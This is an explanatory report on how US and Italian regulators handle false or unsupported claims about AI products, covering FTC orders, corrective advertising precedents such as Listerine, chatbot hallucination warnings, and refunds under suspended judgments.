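The FTC challenged IntelliVision's claims that its facial recognition software had zero bias and was among the most accurate on the market. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*.

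The FTC's order for IntelliVision is stricter than Workado's on one point because it requires "competent and reliable testing", so an expert's opinion without a test is not enough. The company must record the number of images and of different people in them, any changes it made to simulate other angles or lighting, and any information it collected on demographics and skin tone. Comparing error rates between groups is the obvious way to support a claim about bias, and those records would let the FTC see whether IntelliVision had done it. No finite test can show that a difference is exactly zero, so testing could not prove a claim of "zero bias".

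However, if IntelliVision relies on another organisation's tests and can't reasonably get all the records, it need keep only those that are reasonably available. Workado got into trouble by relying on someone else's test, so this exception could let a company keep few records of the evidence that most needs checking.

accessiBe sells a website plug-in called accessWidget, which uses AI to make pages usable by people with disabilities. The company claimed that it could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the international standard. The FTC alleged that it did not do so for all sites, and that accessiBe had passed off paid-for articles and reviews as independent opinion. One non-compliant customer site is enough to disprove a claim about "any website", so this claim was far easier to test than Workado's.

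The FTC's order against accessiBe forbids the company from claiming, without evidence, that its product can make any website compliant or keep a site compliant as its content changes. The company also needs evidence for every claim about the performance of any of its tools that purports to fix accessibility barriers automatically. It may not misrepresent any important fact about any product or service it sells. Before buyers pay, it must tell them that the tool won't fix parts of their site that run on other companies' domains unless those domains use it too. The company also had to pay $1 million.

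| FTC order | Claims that need proof | Proof | Scheduled reports | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | How well any of its products detects AI-made content | Competent and reliable evidence, recent enough, each time it makes the claim | Four | None |
| IntelliVision | Accuracy, lack of bias and spoofing detection of its facial recognition | Competent and reliable testing | One | None |
| accessiBe | Performance of any automated accessibility tool | Competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim | One | $1 million |

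All three orders last 20 years. The accessiBe order best protects against a false claim about the company's next product because one clause covers everything the company sells. The Workado order best protects against claims that become outdated, since it is the only one that mentions timeliness. A drafter could combine the two without much difficulty, and probably should for an AI company.

### Pieces Technologies

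In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software uses generative AI to summarise hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to the National Law Review. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement, called an assurance of voluntary compliance, imposed no penalties.

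Pieces disputed the state's account, Alder reported in the HIPAA Journal. It said that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and covered only how it reported hallucination rates. It also said that the industry had no standard system for classifying such errors by risk. The lack of a standard is a problem for any proof requirement, because the FTC usually requires methods that the profession generally accepts, and a new kind of product may have none. A company can then define "severe" itself, and a narrower definition produces a lower rate without any change in the software.

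But missing standards don't excuse a figure that the company can't support. A rate of 0.001% is one error in 100,000. If a tester finds no severe errors in a sample of summaries, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about three divided by the number of summaries checked. Supporting Pieces's figure would therefore require checking about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records without finding a severe hallucination. If the rate is per sentence, fewer summaries would be needed, which is another reason to make the seller state what it counted. An enforcer should ask how many cases were checked before it asks about definitions.

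Under the *Voluntary Compliance* section of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, a company's breach of an assurance is prima facie evidence that it violated the state's deceptive practices law, meaning that the breach proves the violation unless the company rebuts it. The state can also reopen the matter at any time. Texas therefore starts any second case with much of the proof it needs, whereas the FTC has to show that the company broke its order but can then ask for a penalty for the breach itself.

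### How orders fail

A conduct order can fail to stop false claims, even if the company obeys it, when it covers too few products or people. Workado's detector appeared on two websites under different brand names, and the company itself has changed its name, so an order that named only the "AI Content Detector" would have been easy to escape. The FTC avoided this by covering any product that detects or purports to detect AI-made content. But the order names no individual and binds only the company, its successors, and people who work with it and know of the order, so a founder who left and started an unrelated firm would be free of it. The consent order in the shoe dispute did have individual signatories, and LexBlog warned that such an order may still bind them in new businesses that sell something completely different.

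The proof clause also covers only claims about "effectiveness at detecting" AI content. In April 2024 Workado advertised that the paid version of the detector could turn AI text "into undetectable AI content". The clause probably doesn't cover that claim, because it is about rewriting. It probably doesn't cover claims about Workado's software for writing marketing copy either. False claims about the rewriting feature or the marketing software would still be illegal, but the FTC would have to start a new case, with no penalty for the first offence.

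A less obvious problem arises when a company tests version 1, advertises the result, and leaves the figure on its website while it releases versions 2 and 3. This would violate the Workado order if the old evidence no longer supported the claim. The warning sign is that the newest test on file is older than the version on sale. An order could make this simpler by requiring a new test before the company applies an accuracy figure to a new version.

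Implied claims are the hardest to police. Workado could delete "98%" from its website and still have its tool give each text a score. Many users would read "97% AI" as a 97% chance that a machine wrote the text, even if no one had tested that. The order covers implied claims as well as express ones, but someone has to establish what buyers take a page to mean. An enforcer can do this by showing the page to a few hundred likely customers and asking how often they expect the tool to be right.

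These failures are unlikely to appear in a compliance report, because the company writes it. Lying in the report would be perjury, but a company that has convinced itself its test is sound can sign honestly. An investigator can check from outside with little effort by saving the sales pages on the day of the order and every few months afterwards, buying the product as an ordinary customer, and running the same set of texts through each new version, adding text from the latest AI models. If the claims stay the same while the results get worse, the investigator knows which records to demand.

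Workado, like Cox, stopped making its accuracy claims before any order required it to. The claims were gone from its website by late June 2024, ten months before the FTC announced the settlement. The investigation may well have prompted their removal, but the order is meant to keep them from coming back.

### When companies break orders

Under the FTC Act of 1914, the FTC could only issue cease-and-desist orders, which businesses could "effectively violate without penalty" (Villafranco and deLorimier, 2026). Congress later added penalties, and the largest so far came out of a consent order with Facebook.

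That order, which became final in August 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting the privacy of its users' information. At the time, the page where users set their privacy preferences carried a warning that apps used by their friends could also see what they shared. According to the FTC, Facebook removed the warning four months after the order became final but kept sharing the data until at least June 2018. In July 2019, after a year-long investigation, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The commissioners approved the deal by three votes to two.

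Facebook removed the warning from a page that anyone with an account could read, and the penalty came six and a half years later. The FTC evidently thought its original monitoring had been too weak, because the new order was much stricter. It set up an independent privacy committee on the board, required chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter, and barred the outside assessor from relying mainly on what management said. In the Workado case, EPIC asked for a very small version of this last requirement, an assessor who has to gather evidence independently.

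In 2023 the FTC accused Meta, as Facebook is now called, of breaching the stronger order too, and tried to add new restrictions. Meta sued, and an appeals court revived its challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). The dispute was still going on in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). If the FTC's 2023 accusation is right, it is doubtful that the $5 billion penalty for the first breach changed the company's conduct much.

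Violating an order can also lead to refunds. Kosa and Yarows (2025), in *Hudson Cook Enforcement Alert*, describe a provider of business credit reports that agreed to pay $5.7 million, including $3.7 million for its customers, for allegedly violating a 2022 order.

If the order came from a federal court rather than the FTC's own tribunal, the agency can ask the judge to hold the company in contempt. According to Truth in Advertising's *FTC Says Telemarketing Firm at it Again* (2013), the FTC did so that year against Suntasia Marketing, a telemarketing company that had accepted an injunction in 2008 after allegedly charging people's bank accounts without their consent. Contempt can lead to prison, and by late 2001 an FTC programme against people who broke its court orders had led to sentences totalling 27 years for 12 people. For an operator who opens a new company after every settlement,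 the threat of prison is probably a better deterrent than a fine the old company can't pay.

These cases show that companies break FTC orders, sometimes within months, but not how often, because companies that obey their orders don't make the news. The cases against Facebook and the telemarketers also involve conduct very different from inflating an accuracy figure. Removing a number from a website costs less than changing how a social network shares data, so a firm like Workado has less reason to break its order.

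It is uncertain whether the FTC has taken action over a breach of any AI order. Its announcements of the Workado, IntelliVision and accessiBe orders date from when the orders were issued, so they can't show whether the FTC later enforced them. All three orders became final in 2025, and Workado's first compliance report was not due until August 2026. If the FTC takes as long as it did with Facebook, a penalty for a 2025 breach would not come until about 2032.

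## Correcting what buyers already believe

Removing the 98% figure from Workado's website does nothing for a marketer who subscribed because of it and still trusts the detector, since few people notice when an advertisement stops running. Using the detector is unlikely to change the marketer's mind either. If it labels a freelancer's article as human-written, the marketer will probably never learn whether that was correct. The email that Workado has to send its subscribers is meant for such people.

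In the FTC's case against Warner-Lambert, which had advertised its mouthwash Listerine for decades as a defence against colds, marketing experts estimated how long people would keep believing the claim after the advertisements stopped. One expected the share of believers, 59% in 1971, to hold for about two years and to remain high after five. Another thought that belief would fall by at most 5% a year, according to Swindle (1999), in *Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part*. At 5% a year, the share would take more than 13 years to halve.

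An enforcer can try to correct buyers' false beliefs with a notice to past customers, corrective advertising to the public, or a standing warning inside the product. A notice reaches customers who have already paid, including those who have since left, but not people who saw the original advertisement and are still deciding. Corrective advertising reaches whoever sees the company's advertisements, so mostly future buyers. A standing warning reaches only the product's users, old and new, when they rely on it.

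### The "robot lawyer" email

DoNotPay sold an online subscription promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". It claimed its AI could draft legal demand letters, start cases in small claims court and check a business's website for legal violations. According to the FTC, DoNotPay never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human one, and it did not hire or retain any lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

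The commissioners approved the final order in January 2025 by five votes to none. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, and it may not advertise that its service works like a lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim. The evidence requirement also covers any other DoNotPay internet service that purports to do professional work, including accounting, translation and medicine.

The order also made DoNotPay find everyone who had newly subscribed between 1 January 2021 and 31 December 2023 and email them within 180 days, by mid-July 2025. If it found more such customers within the year, it had 30 days to write to them. After a year it had to report, under penalty of perjury, how many customers it had identified. It did not have to contact anyone whose email address it didn't have.

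The FTC wrote the email, which has the subject line "DoNotPay Settlement of FTC False Advertising Case". In it, DoNotPay tells customers that the FTC considers some of its advertising false and poorly supported, including the claim about working like a human lawyer. DoNotPay says that it neither admits nor denies this, has stopped making these claims, and won't make them again without adequate proof. The email links to more information about the settlement.

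On its case page, the FTC had described the planned notice as a warning about the limitations of the service's legal features, but the email contains no such warning. A subscriber who sent a DoNotPay demand letter in 2022 would learn that a government agency and a company disagreed about advertising, but not whether to worry about the letter. Much of the text is about what DoNotPay will advertise in future, which is of little use to someone who has already bought the service. The email also doesn't mention refunds, although the order requires DoNotPay to give the FTC the customer information it needs to pay them.

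The FTC couldn't have written that the letters were defective, because it hadn't shown that. It had alleged only that nobody had checked. But it could have stated that allegation in a way customers could act on, without the company admitting anything, for example: "The FTC says we never tested whether our legal documents were as good as a lawyer's. If you are relying on one, ask a lawyer to look at it."

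The email also came late. Someone who joined in January 2021 might have received it four and a half years later, when the deadline for bringing a small claim could easily have passed.

An earlier FTC settlement required more than DoNotPay's. In 2020 the FTC sued companies that sold "unlimited" calling plans to the families of prisoners. The plans provided no talk time and had cost customers more than a million dollars. According to *Correcting Corrective Advertising* (Gupta 2023), the 2021 settlement required the companies to email a correction to a list of customers chosen by the FTC and to post it, in wording the FTC specified, on all their consumer-facing websites for two years. The website notice reaches prospective buyers, whom the emails would miss. DoNotPay's order requires no such notice, so in 2025 its site no longer made the "robot lawyer" claim but did not explain why.

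### Listerine and the power to order a correction

Corrective advertising has a firmer legal basis than its rare use suggests. That basis is mostly the Listerine case. Warner-Lambert had sold the mouthwash since 1879 with an unchanged formula and had advertised it directly to consumers since 1921. The FTC issued a complaint in 1972, and after hearings with 46 witnesses it found that Listerine neither prevents colds nor makes them milder. It ordered the company to stop claiming otherwise and to put a correction in its future advertisements.

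Warner-Lambert argued that the FTC Act only lets the agency order a company to stop a deceptive practice. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Warner-Lambert Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, Wright (1977) rejected this argument. He reasoned that if Listerine kept selling on the reputation its cold claims had built, even advertisements that never mentioned colds would continue to deceive buyers. He relied on older cases such as that of Royal Baking Powder, which had advertised for 60 years that its powder contained cream of tartar, then switched to cheaper phosphate and kept nearly the same label. Royal had to tell the public about the change. An AI company that wins customers with one model and then quietly moves them to a cheaper one under the same name is in much the same position.

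Wright approved a test with two questions:

1. Did the advertisements play a substantial part in creating or reinforcing a false belief about the product?
2. Would the belief linger after the advertisements stopped?

If the answer to both questions is yes, the FTC may order a correction. Wright found it peculiar that a company that had spent millions on commercials would argue that they had no effect on what people believed.

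The order set rules to keep Warner-Lambert from hiding the correction. Every Listerine advertisement had to include the sentence "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity". In print, the sentence had to be at least as large as the main text and set apart from it. On television, an announcer had to speak it while it appeared on screen, with no music or other sound. The requirement lasted until the company had spent about $10 million on Listerine advertising, roughly a year's budget, so advertising less would only postpone the correction. Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine* reported that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

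The court did strike out the opening words, "Contrary to prior advertising". Wright thought the other rules would attract enough attention, and that the phrase would otherwise only humiliate the company. He left open requiring such a confession in "an egregious case of deliberate deception". Cox's coaching of its sales staff might qualify as such a case, if the FTC ever had to prove one.

Judge Robb dissented on this part of the order. Congress had recently passed Section 19, which lets a court order "public notification" only if the seller should have known that it was being dishonest. Robb argued that it would be strange for the FTC to have the same power over an honest seller. Wright answered that public notification is meant to make up for harm to past customers, while corrective advertising protects future ones. If he was right, the FTC can win corrective advertising in its first order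 against a company that fights the case, but may need the slow second step of Section 19 to force that company to write to the people it already misled. In a settlement the company can agree to either, as DoNotPay did.

If an advertiser uses the *Intuit* ruling to escape an in-house FTC order, a federal court could presumably still order a correction as part of an injunction, because a correction deals with future sales. Gupta argues that *AMG* gives the FTC a reason to use corrections more. The order over the prisoners' calling plans came from a federal court, although the companies had agreed to it.

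### Doan's pills and the proof that a belief lingers

The FTC did not win another litigated order for corrective advertising until 1999. In three painkiller cases in the early 1980s, its staff failed to prove both parts of the Listerine test, and the commissioners declined to order a correction.

The 1999 case concerned Doan's, a brand of back pain pills. From 1988 to 1996 its owners spent about $65 million on advertisements that presented Doan's as a remedy for back pain and pointed out that it contained an ingredient other over-the-counter painkillers lacked. Both statements were true, but together they implied that Doan's worked better than its rivals, for which there was no evidence. The FTC ordered Novartis, which by then owned the brand, to state in its advertisements that there was no evidence Doan's was more effective than other pain relievers for back pain. The requirement lasted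 at least a year, and continued until the company had spent about $8 million on advertising, the budget for an average year. Radio and television spots of 15 seconds or less were exempt.

The main evidence that the belief had lasted was a survey from December 1996, six months after the campaign ended. It found that 77% of Doan's users and 45% of people who knew the brand but didn't use it thought it was better than other brands for back pain. Henderson (2000), in *Novartis Corporation and Novartis Consumer Health, Inc., Petitioners, v. Federal Trade Commission*, called the evidence "thin and somewhat fragmentary" but upheld the order.

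Swindle, one of the commissioners, had agreed that the advertising was deceptive but opposed the correction, and his objections were serious. Many users of every other brand in the survey also thought their painkiller was best for back pain, so a good part of the 77% was ordinary brand loyalty. After adjustments, the FTC's own expert put the excess for Doan's at 20 to 25%. Nobody had asked the participants whether they had seen the advertisements. In other tests, only 1% to 8% of viewers could recall the claim one or three days after watching. Unit sales of Doan's had fallen during the first five years of the campaign. A belief measured in 1996 might well have faded before the correction was due to end, in mid-2000 at the earliest. Swindle wanted an estimate, in years, of how long the belief would last, but the expert had offered phrases like "quite some time".

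An enforcer could avoid most of these problems by running a survey as soon as it opens a case about an AI product. The survey should ask what people believe about the product and two or three rivals, and whether they remember the seller's claims. The enforcer can repeat it six months after the claims stop to measure how quickly the beliefs fade. If 60% of a detector's customers think it nearly infallible, but 50% of its rivals' customers think the same of theirs, the seller's own advertising probably accounts for about 10 points, and correcting that seller's claims won't do much to reduce the other 50.

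### What the Listerine correction achieved

Warner-Lambert ran the Listerine correction for 18 months. Researchers tested it both in the laboratory and in national surveys, and got very different results.

Armstrong, Gurol and Russ, in *A Comparison of the Listerine Corrective Advertisement with Specially Designed Corrective Messages*, showed three groups deceptive Listerine commercials, corrective ones, and commercials for other products. One group saw the correction that had run on television. The others saw corrections that the researchers had designed, attributed either to the company or to the FTC. For each of three false claims, the researchers multiplied how strongly a person believed the claim by how much it mattered to them, then added the three results to get that person's score.

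| Study | What people saw | Fall in false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The real television correction | 62% (score from 8.1 to 3.1) |
| Laboratory | A correction attributed to the company | 73% (5.3 to 1.4) |
| Laboratory | A correction attributed to the FTC | 71% (8.2 to 2.4) |
| National survey by the same researchers | The 18-month campaign | 21% in salient beliefs |
| National survey by Mazis | The 18-month campaign | 11% in beliefs, 6% in how much they mattered |

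The laboratory figures can't be used to rank the corrections, because the company-source group started from a much lower score and the researchers found no significant difference between the real advertisement and the FTC version. The gap between the laboratory and survey results stands out more. People in a laboratory have to watch, but Armstrong and colleagues suggested that viewers at home could easily miss a sentence that Warner-Lambert had inserted into an old bad-breath commercial they had seen many times. Armstrong and colleagues also thought that beliefs are harder to shift when they are long held or when experience seems to confirm them. Most colds clear up on their own, so gargling will eventually seem to work for anyone who does it.

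Even 11% may overstate the campaign's effect. One expert in the case had expected belief to fade by up to 5% a year without any correction, or about 7% over 18 months. If he was right, the $10 million of corrective advertising accounted for as little as 4 of the 11 points.

Other studies are somewhat more encouraging. Gupta cites a 2015 experiment in which people who saw a misleading prescription drug advertisement and then a correction believed the false claims less, and a field study in which a correction for the motor oil additive STP affected people's intention to buy it. In a 1972 experiment, it made no difference whether the correction came from the government, a consumer group, the brand itself or a competitor. An email from the seller may therefore work as well as one from the FTC, and the seller already has buyers' addresses.

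Corrections seem to hurt a company's reputation only slightly. *The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image* (Armstrong, Franke and Russ, 1982) found a small but significant drop in Warner-Lambert's image over four waves of telephone surveys. A company that has had to run a correction may still make false claims later. STP, for example, paid $888,000 in 1995 for new false claims that violated its 1976 order.

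Delay weakens corrections further. In 2006, the US government's racketeering case against the tobacco companies led to an order for corrective statements, but the companies appealed and negotiated for more than fifteen years, and the statements for shops were not due until July 2023. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Gupta that people's beliefs are already set by the time such corrections appear, and that the correction can revive the old story.

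### Corrective advertising for AI products

Listerine had the same formula for a century, so the correction stayed true for as long as it ran. AI products change every few months. A sentence such as "our assistant cannot book appointments" could become false before the company finished the required spending, and the order would then force it to mislead people by understating what its product can do. An order for an AI product should let the correction lapse once the company has evidence that satisfies the proof clause.

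Tying a correction's duration to the advertising budget also works badly for companies that sell through their own websites and their founders' social media posts, which cost almost nothing. Gupta proposes that the FTC set standard terms in advance. The correction's budget would depend on the company's usual spending, the cost of the deceptive campaign and the number of customers affected, and the correction would run in the medium that carried the false claim unless another would now reach those customers better. An AI start-up would post the correction on its home page, its app store listing and the accounts that made the claim, for a fixed period or until a set number of people had seen it.

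Most of the AI cases so far don't need a public campaign. Workado and Cox sold to business customers whose names they had, and there is no sign that the general public held any view of their products. Notifying those customers directly is cheaper than a campaign and reaches a larger share of the people who were misled. Corrective advertising makes more sense for a consumer product with a national campaign and a defect that persists. Apple's campaign for Apple Intelligence was big enough, but much of what Apple had advertised as available arrived within months, so a correction that took years to win would have come after those claims had become true.

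### Italy's warnings inside chatbots

Italy has used standing warnings in three cases about what companies had failed to tell users. In spring 2025 its consumer and competition authority began investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, which makes the chatbot Le Chat, and the Turkish company behind Nova AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. It suspected them of not clearly warning users about hallucinations. It reasoned that choosing to use a chatbot, even a free one, is a commercial decision under the Italian Consumer Code, so leaving out important information can be an unfair commercial practice.

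The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed all three cases with commitments, which are promises that a company offers and the authority makes binding. It did not find that any of the companies had broken the law, and it imposed no fines. PPC Land (2026) published the details, with the warnings translated here from Italian:

| Service | Warning | Where it appears | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
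| DeepSeek | "AI-generated content. Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies" | Permanently at the bottom of the chat input box, and on the sign-up page before the registration button | 90 days; report to the authority within 120 |
| Le Chat (web) | "Le Chat may make errors. Check the responses. Learn more" | Permanently below the chat bar, before and after login | One day |
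| Le Chat (app) | "Possible errors in responses. Learn more" | Same | One week |
| Nova AI | "AI responses may not be accurate. Make sure to verify the information is correct" | On the web platform, above the chat window in the app, and on the sign-up page | 60 days; report within 90 |

The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* described a 120-day window for all three companies, but according to PPC Land, the 120 days are DeepSeek's deadline for reporting that it has complied. If a company breaks its commitments, the authority can reopen the case and fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. For repeated breaches, it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days.

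DeepSeek made the most extensive promises. Before the investigation, it showed only a general notice, with no Italian version, that its answers came from an AI and were "for reference only", according to the advertising lawyers' network GALA. It agreed to translate its terms and conditions and to add a second warning inside its answers to questions about medicine, law or finance.

DeepSeek also promised to reduce the errors themselves, which a banner does not do. It will filter poor material out of its training data, train the model further on specialised questions and answers, and give it live access to outside sources, favouring authoritative ones. The authority accepted that current technology can't prevent hallucinations entirely. But DeepSeek has to report only that it has taken these steps, so an inspector could not tell from the report whether its error rate had fallen. A better commitment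 would require DeepSeek to measure its error rate on a fixed set of questions before and after the changes, and to let the authority rerun the test.

The Nova AI case also corrected a capability claim. Users could not easily tell whether the app was a new AI that combined other chatbots' answers or just a single interface to them. It is just an interface, and the company agreed to make that clear. Its new slogan describes a single interface to several AI models, "delivering efficiency of use through aggregation". The word "aggregation" is unfortunate, because a user might well take it to mean that the app combines the models' answers.

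Italy's communications regulator thought the chatbots fell under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces. It declined to give an opinion in any of the three cases but reserved the right to act separately. The commitments bind only these three companies, though GALA expects others to read them as guidance.

### Why warnings fail

The Italian banners fix the placement of disclosures, which is their most obvious weakness. The authority wanted users to see the warning where they rely on the answer, rather than in the terms and conditions.

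They do less about vagueness. A warning that answers "may contain inaccuracies" is equally true of a chatbot that is wrong once in a thousand answers and one that is wrong every third time, so the user cannot tell how much checking is worthwhile or which answers to check. The FTC once tested several ways of disclosing salt or saturated fat content in food advertisements: grams alone, grams with a percentage of the recommended daily amount, those figures with a health warning, and a warning in words alone. Someone could test AI warnings the same way, comparing the Italian wording with something like "In our tests, one in eight legal citations did not exist". Companies would need proof for such a figure, as for any other claim about accuracy, which is probably one reason they prefer "may".

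Regular users will see a banner that never changes hundreds of times within a few weeks, and most will stop reading it, much as television viewers may have missed the sentence in a familiar Listerine commercial. DeepSeek's second warning is more likely to be read because it appears only with some answers, though a doctor or lawyer who sees it all day will presumably stop reading it too.

The hardest case is a warning that contradicts the headline. If a company calls its product a robot lawyer and adds underneath that it doesn't give legal advice, readers have to decide which statement to believe, and the headline is usually what attracted them. Sometimes the seller has to change the headline or the name, as Tesla did with its product names. A settling company can also undercut its own correction by telling the press it did nothing wrong. The SEC no longer forbids such denials, having ended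 its no-denial policy.

An authority that orders a warning can run a simple test of whether it works. It could recruit 1,000 users and show a banner to a random half of them. Each user would get 20 answers, 4 of them wrong, and decide whether to accept or check each one. Suppose users without the banner accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, while users with it accept 81% and 63%. The banner group accepts fewer wrong answers, and with 2,000 decisions about wrong answers in each group, the 7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

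But the banner has only made users 10% more suspicious of everything. Counting both accepting a right answer and checking a wrong one as good decisions, they made 15.6 out of 20 without the banner and about 14.4 with it. They check more answers that were right and still accept most of the wrong ones. A good warning would lower acceptance of wrong answers much more than of right ones, and a general banner can hardly do that because it looks the same next to both. A warning attached to the kinds of answer that are most often wrong might do it. Repeating the test with the same people two months later would show how much of the effect lasts once they are used to the banner.

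## Returning money to buyers

The email that DoNotPay had to send its subscribers didn't mention refunds. How much buyers get back from a settlement depends on how much they lost, how much the judgment orders the seller to pay, how much the seller pays, and how much is left after the cost of finding and paying buyers. These four sums are easy to confuse. A judgment against a small company can be hundreds of times what the company pays.

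### Air AI's $18 million and $50,000

Air AI, based in Phoenix, sold two products, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025). The Access Card combined business coaching with software tools and cost $15,000 to $30,000. A licence to use and resell the company's conversational AI cost $25,000 to $100,000. Air AI seems to have set prices by what each customer could afford.

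The company claimed that its AI could hold phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes, sound like a real person and do a full-time agent's job without training. It told prospective licensees that someone had brought in $450,000 in the first thirty days and that signing up a single large business could earn them a million dollars a month.

The FTC alleged that the AI often could not place outbound calls, book appointments or take down an email address, and that users had to write out an answer to every question a caller might ask. One licensee spent months building an agent to answer questions about a building company's floor plans. It read out parts of the script that callers weren't supposed to hear, hung up on people and made up answers, and he never showed it to the company. Another advertised tool, an analytics program called Sherlock, never appeared.

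Air AI also promised refunds. One contract offered a full refund to buyers who had not doubled their money within six months. Salespeople brought up the guarantee whenever a customer hesitated and used it to talk one man out of cancelling during his first 72 hours. Another customer, who could afford only a $2,500 deposit, borrowed $17,000 for the rest because the guarantee made the purchase seem safe.

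Air AI rarely paid refunds. In August 2024 one of its owners, Ryan O'Donnell, emailed several customers waiting for refunds to say that the owners had used up their savings and credit and given up their apartment. "We are completely out of cash", he wrote. The company kept selling licences, and one customer worried that any refund he got would come from the next buyer's money.

The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025 and estimated that the company had taken in about $19 million. On 24 March 2026 it filed a settlement with an $18 million judgment, of which the defendants had to pay $50,000 within 60 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026). The FTC described the order as proposed because it takes effect only when a judge signs it.

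The payment is about 0.28% of the judgment. Buyers spent $19 million, so they would get back 26 cents for every $100, or $263 on a $100,000 licence. The man who borrowed $17,000 would get about $51 and still owe the lender.

The costs of tracing buyers and sending them money would reduce even those amounts. If the average buyer spent $20,000, there were about 950 buyers, and each one's share is about $53 before those costs. If Air AI's order, like Cox's, lets the FTC spend leftover money on other relief, some of the $50,000 may never reach a buyer.

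### What suspending a judgment does

The $17.95 million that Air AI does not have to pay is a suspended judgment. The FTC's orders against Growth Cave, a seller of business opportunities whose buyers lost nearly $50 million, also use suspended judgments. The defendants first gave the FTC sworn statements of everything they owned, then agreed to a judgment for the whole loss and to hand over specified assets. Once they hand over those assets, the court suspends the rest. If the FTC later proves that a defendant hid an asset or lied about its value, that defendant owes the full sum with interest, minus whatever they have already paid.

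The suspended part therefore works as a penalty for lying about finances. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, lists 22 sets of financial information that the FTC relied on for one of the two chief executives alone, including emails about the sale of a Rolls-Royce. If he goes bankrupt, he also can't dispute the FTC's allegations to escape the debt. A defendant who reported his finances honestly owes nothing more, even if he gets rich five years later.

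Giving up that future income is the most questionable part of the bargain. If each of Air AI's three owners had agreed to pay $500 a month for ten years, the total would have been $180,000, more than three times what they actually agreed to pay. The FTC would have to collect the payments, and some defendants would stop making them, or refuse to settle and spend what they had left on lawyers. These are reasons to keep a payment plan simple, but they seem weak reasons to reject one when the alternative is a quarter of a cent on the dollar.

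Adding up the judgments in the announcements can also count one loss several times. Growth Cave's operations manager and its two chief executives settled in three separate orders, each with a judgment of $48,597,538. These add up to almost $146 million, but the executives' liability is joint and several, so the FTC can collect from any of them only until it has received $48,597,538 in all.

### Four sellers compared

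Click Profit, like FBA Machine, sold online shops and promised to run them for the buyer. It promoted an "AI supercomputer", according to Mondaq. In both cases, the FTC got a court to halt the business before reaching a settlement.

| Seller | Judgment | What the defendants must hand over | What buyers may get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air AI | $18 million, mostly suspended | $50,000 | At most about 26 cents per $100 |
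| FBA Machine | $15.7 million, partly suspended | Funds and assets, and money that the owner's wife received | Depends on the value of the assets |
| Click Profit | Partly suspended | Cash, Florida properties, a Ferrari, an Audi, watches | Depends on the value of the assets |
| Growth Cave | $48.6 million, partly suspended | A house, investments, two investment properties, a Rolls-Royce, a Ferrari, $35,000 from the operations manager and $43,000 from a related company | Depends on what the assets sell for |

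The last column has few figures because the FTC distributes money only after collecting it. When a settlement becomes public, nobody knows how many buyers will get a refund. The size of the judgment is a poor guide, and the list of assets is a better one because someone can estimate what they are worth.

Growth Cave's order gives enough detail to estimate how much buyers could get from the largest item, the house of its co-chief executive Lucas Lee-Tyson. If it sells for $5.2 million, he may keep $772,151, which leaves at most $4.4 million, or about 9% of the judgment. The actual amount will be lower because any mortgage, taxes and agents' fees come out first. His investment accounts also go to the FTC, less the tax on selling them and $100,000 that he may keep. Growth Cave's buyers will therefore probably get back a small fraction of their money, but a much larger one than Air AI's buyers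 will.

A second order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California requires the other chief executive, Osmany Batte, to sell two investment properties and his cars. It also enters a $7.565 million judgment against Friendly Solar, a company that the FTC said received buyers' money without providing anything in return. Pursuing money that went to a relative or an affiliated company is worthwhile only if the money is still there. Friendly Solar has to hand over what was left in two bank accounts, which the FTC put at $43,000.

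### Why small sellers have usually spent the money

A company that sells a $20,000 package over the phone spends much of the price on social media advertising and the people who make the calls, and its owners live on the rest. The FTC alleged that Air AI's owners moved more than $23.6 million between the bank accounts of their six companies. Transfers like these make money harder to trace, but the total doesn't measure buyers' losses because the same dollar can move several times.

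The date of an asset freeze can affect how much money buyers get back. Suppose a seller takes in $500,000 a month for 30 months, $15 million altogether, and spends 80% of it. The owners have $3 million left in bank accounts, houses and cars. Once sales stop, they spend $150,000 a month on lawyers and living expenses. A freeze on the last day of sales would save 20 cents for each dollar that buyers paid. A freeze a year later would save 8 cents, and after 20 months nothing would be left to freeze.

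In the Growth Cave case, the FTC asked for an asset freeze on the day it sued, 10 February 2025. It didn't warn the defendants, who could otherwise have emptied an account in an afternoon. The judge granted the freeze three days later. The assets that Lee-Tyson and Batte are now selling stayed under court control for most of the following year, and the court relaxed the freeze only to let them sell assets for the buyers' benefit.

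A receiver, whom the court appoints to take control of a business, can look for money beyond the seller's own accounts. In the Click Profit case, the receiver controls assets that include money in asset protection trusts and reserves that payment processors held back from the company's sales, according to the FTC. Processors hold these reserves to cover disputed charges, so a seller that has emptied its own accounts may still have money there. But the receiver's fees usually come out of the same money, so appointing one is a poor choice when there is little to find.

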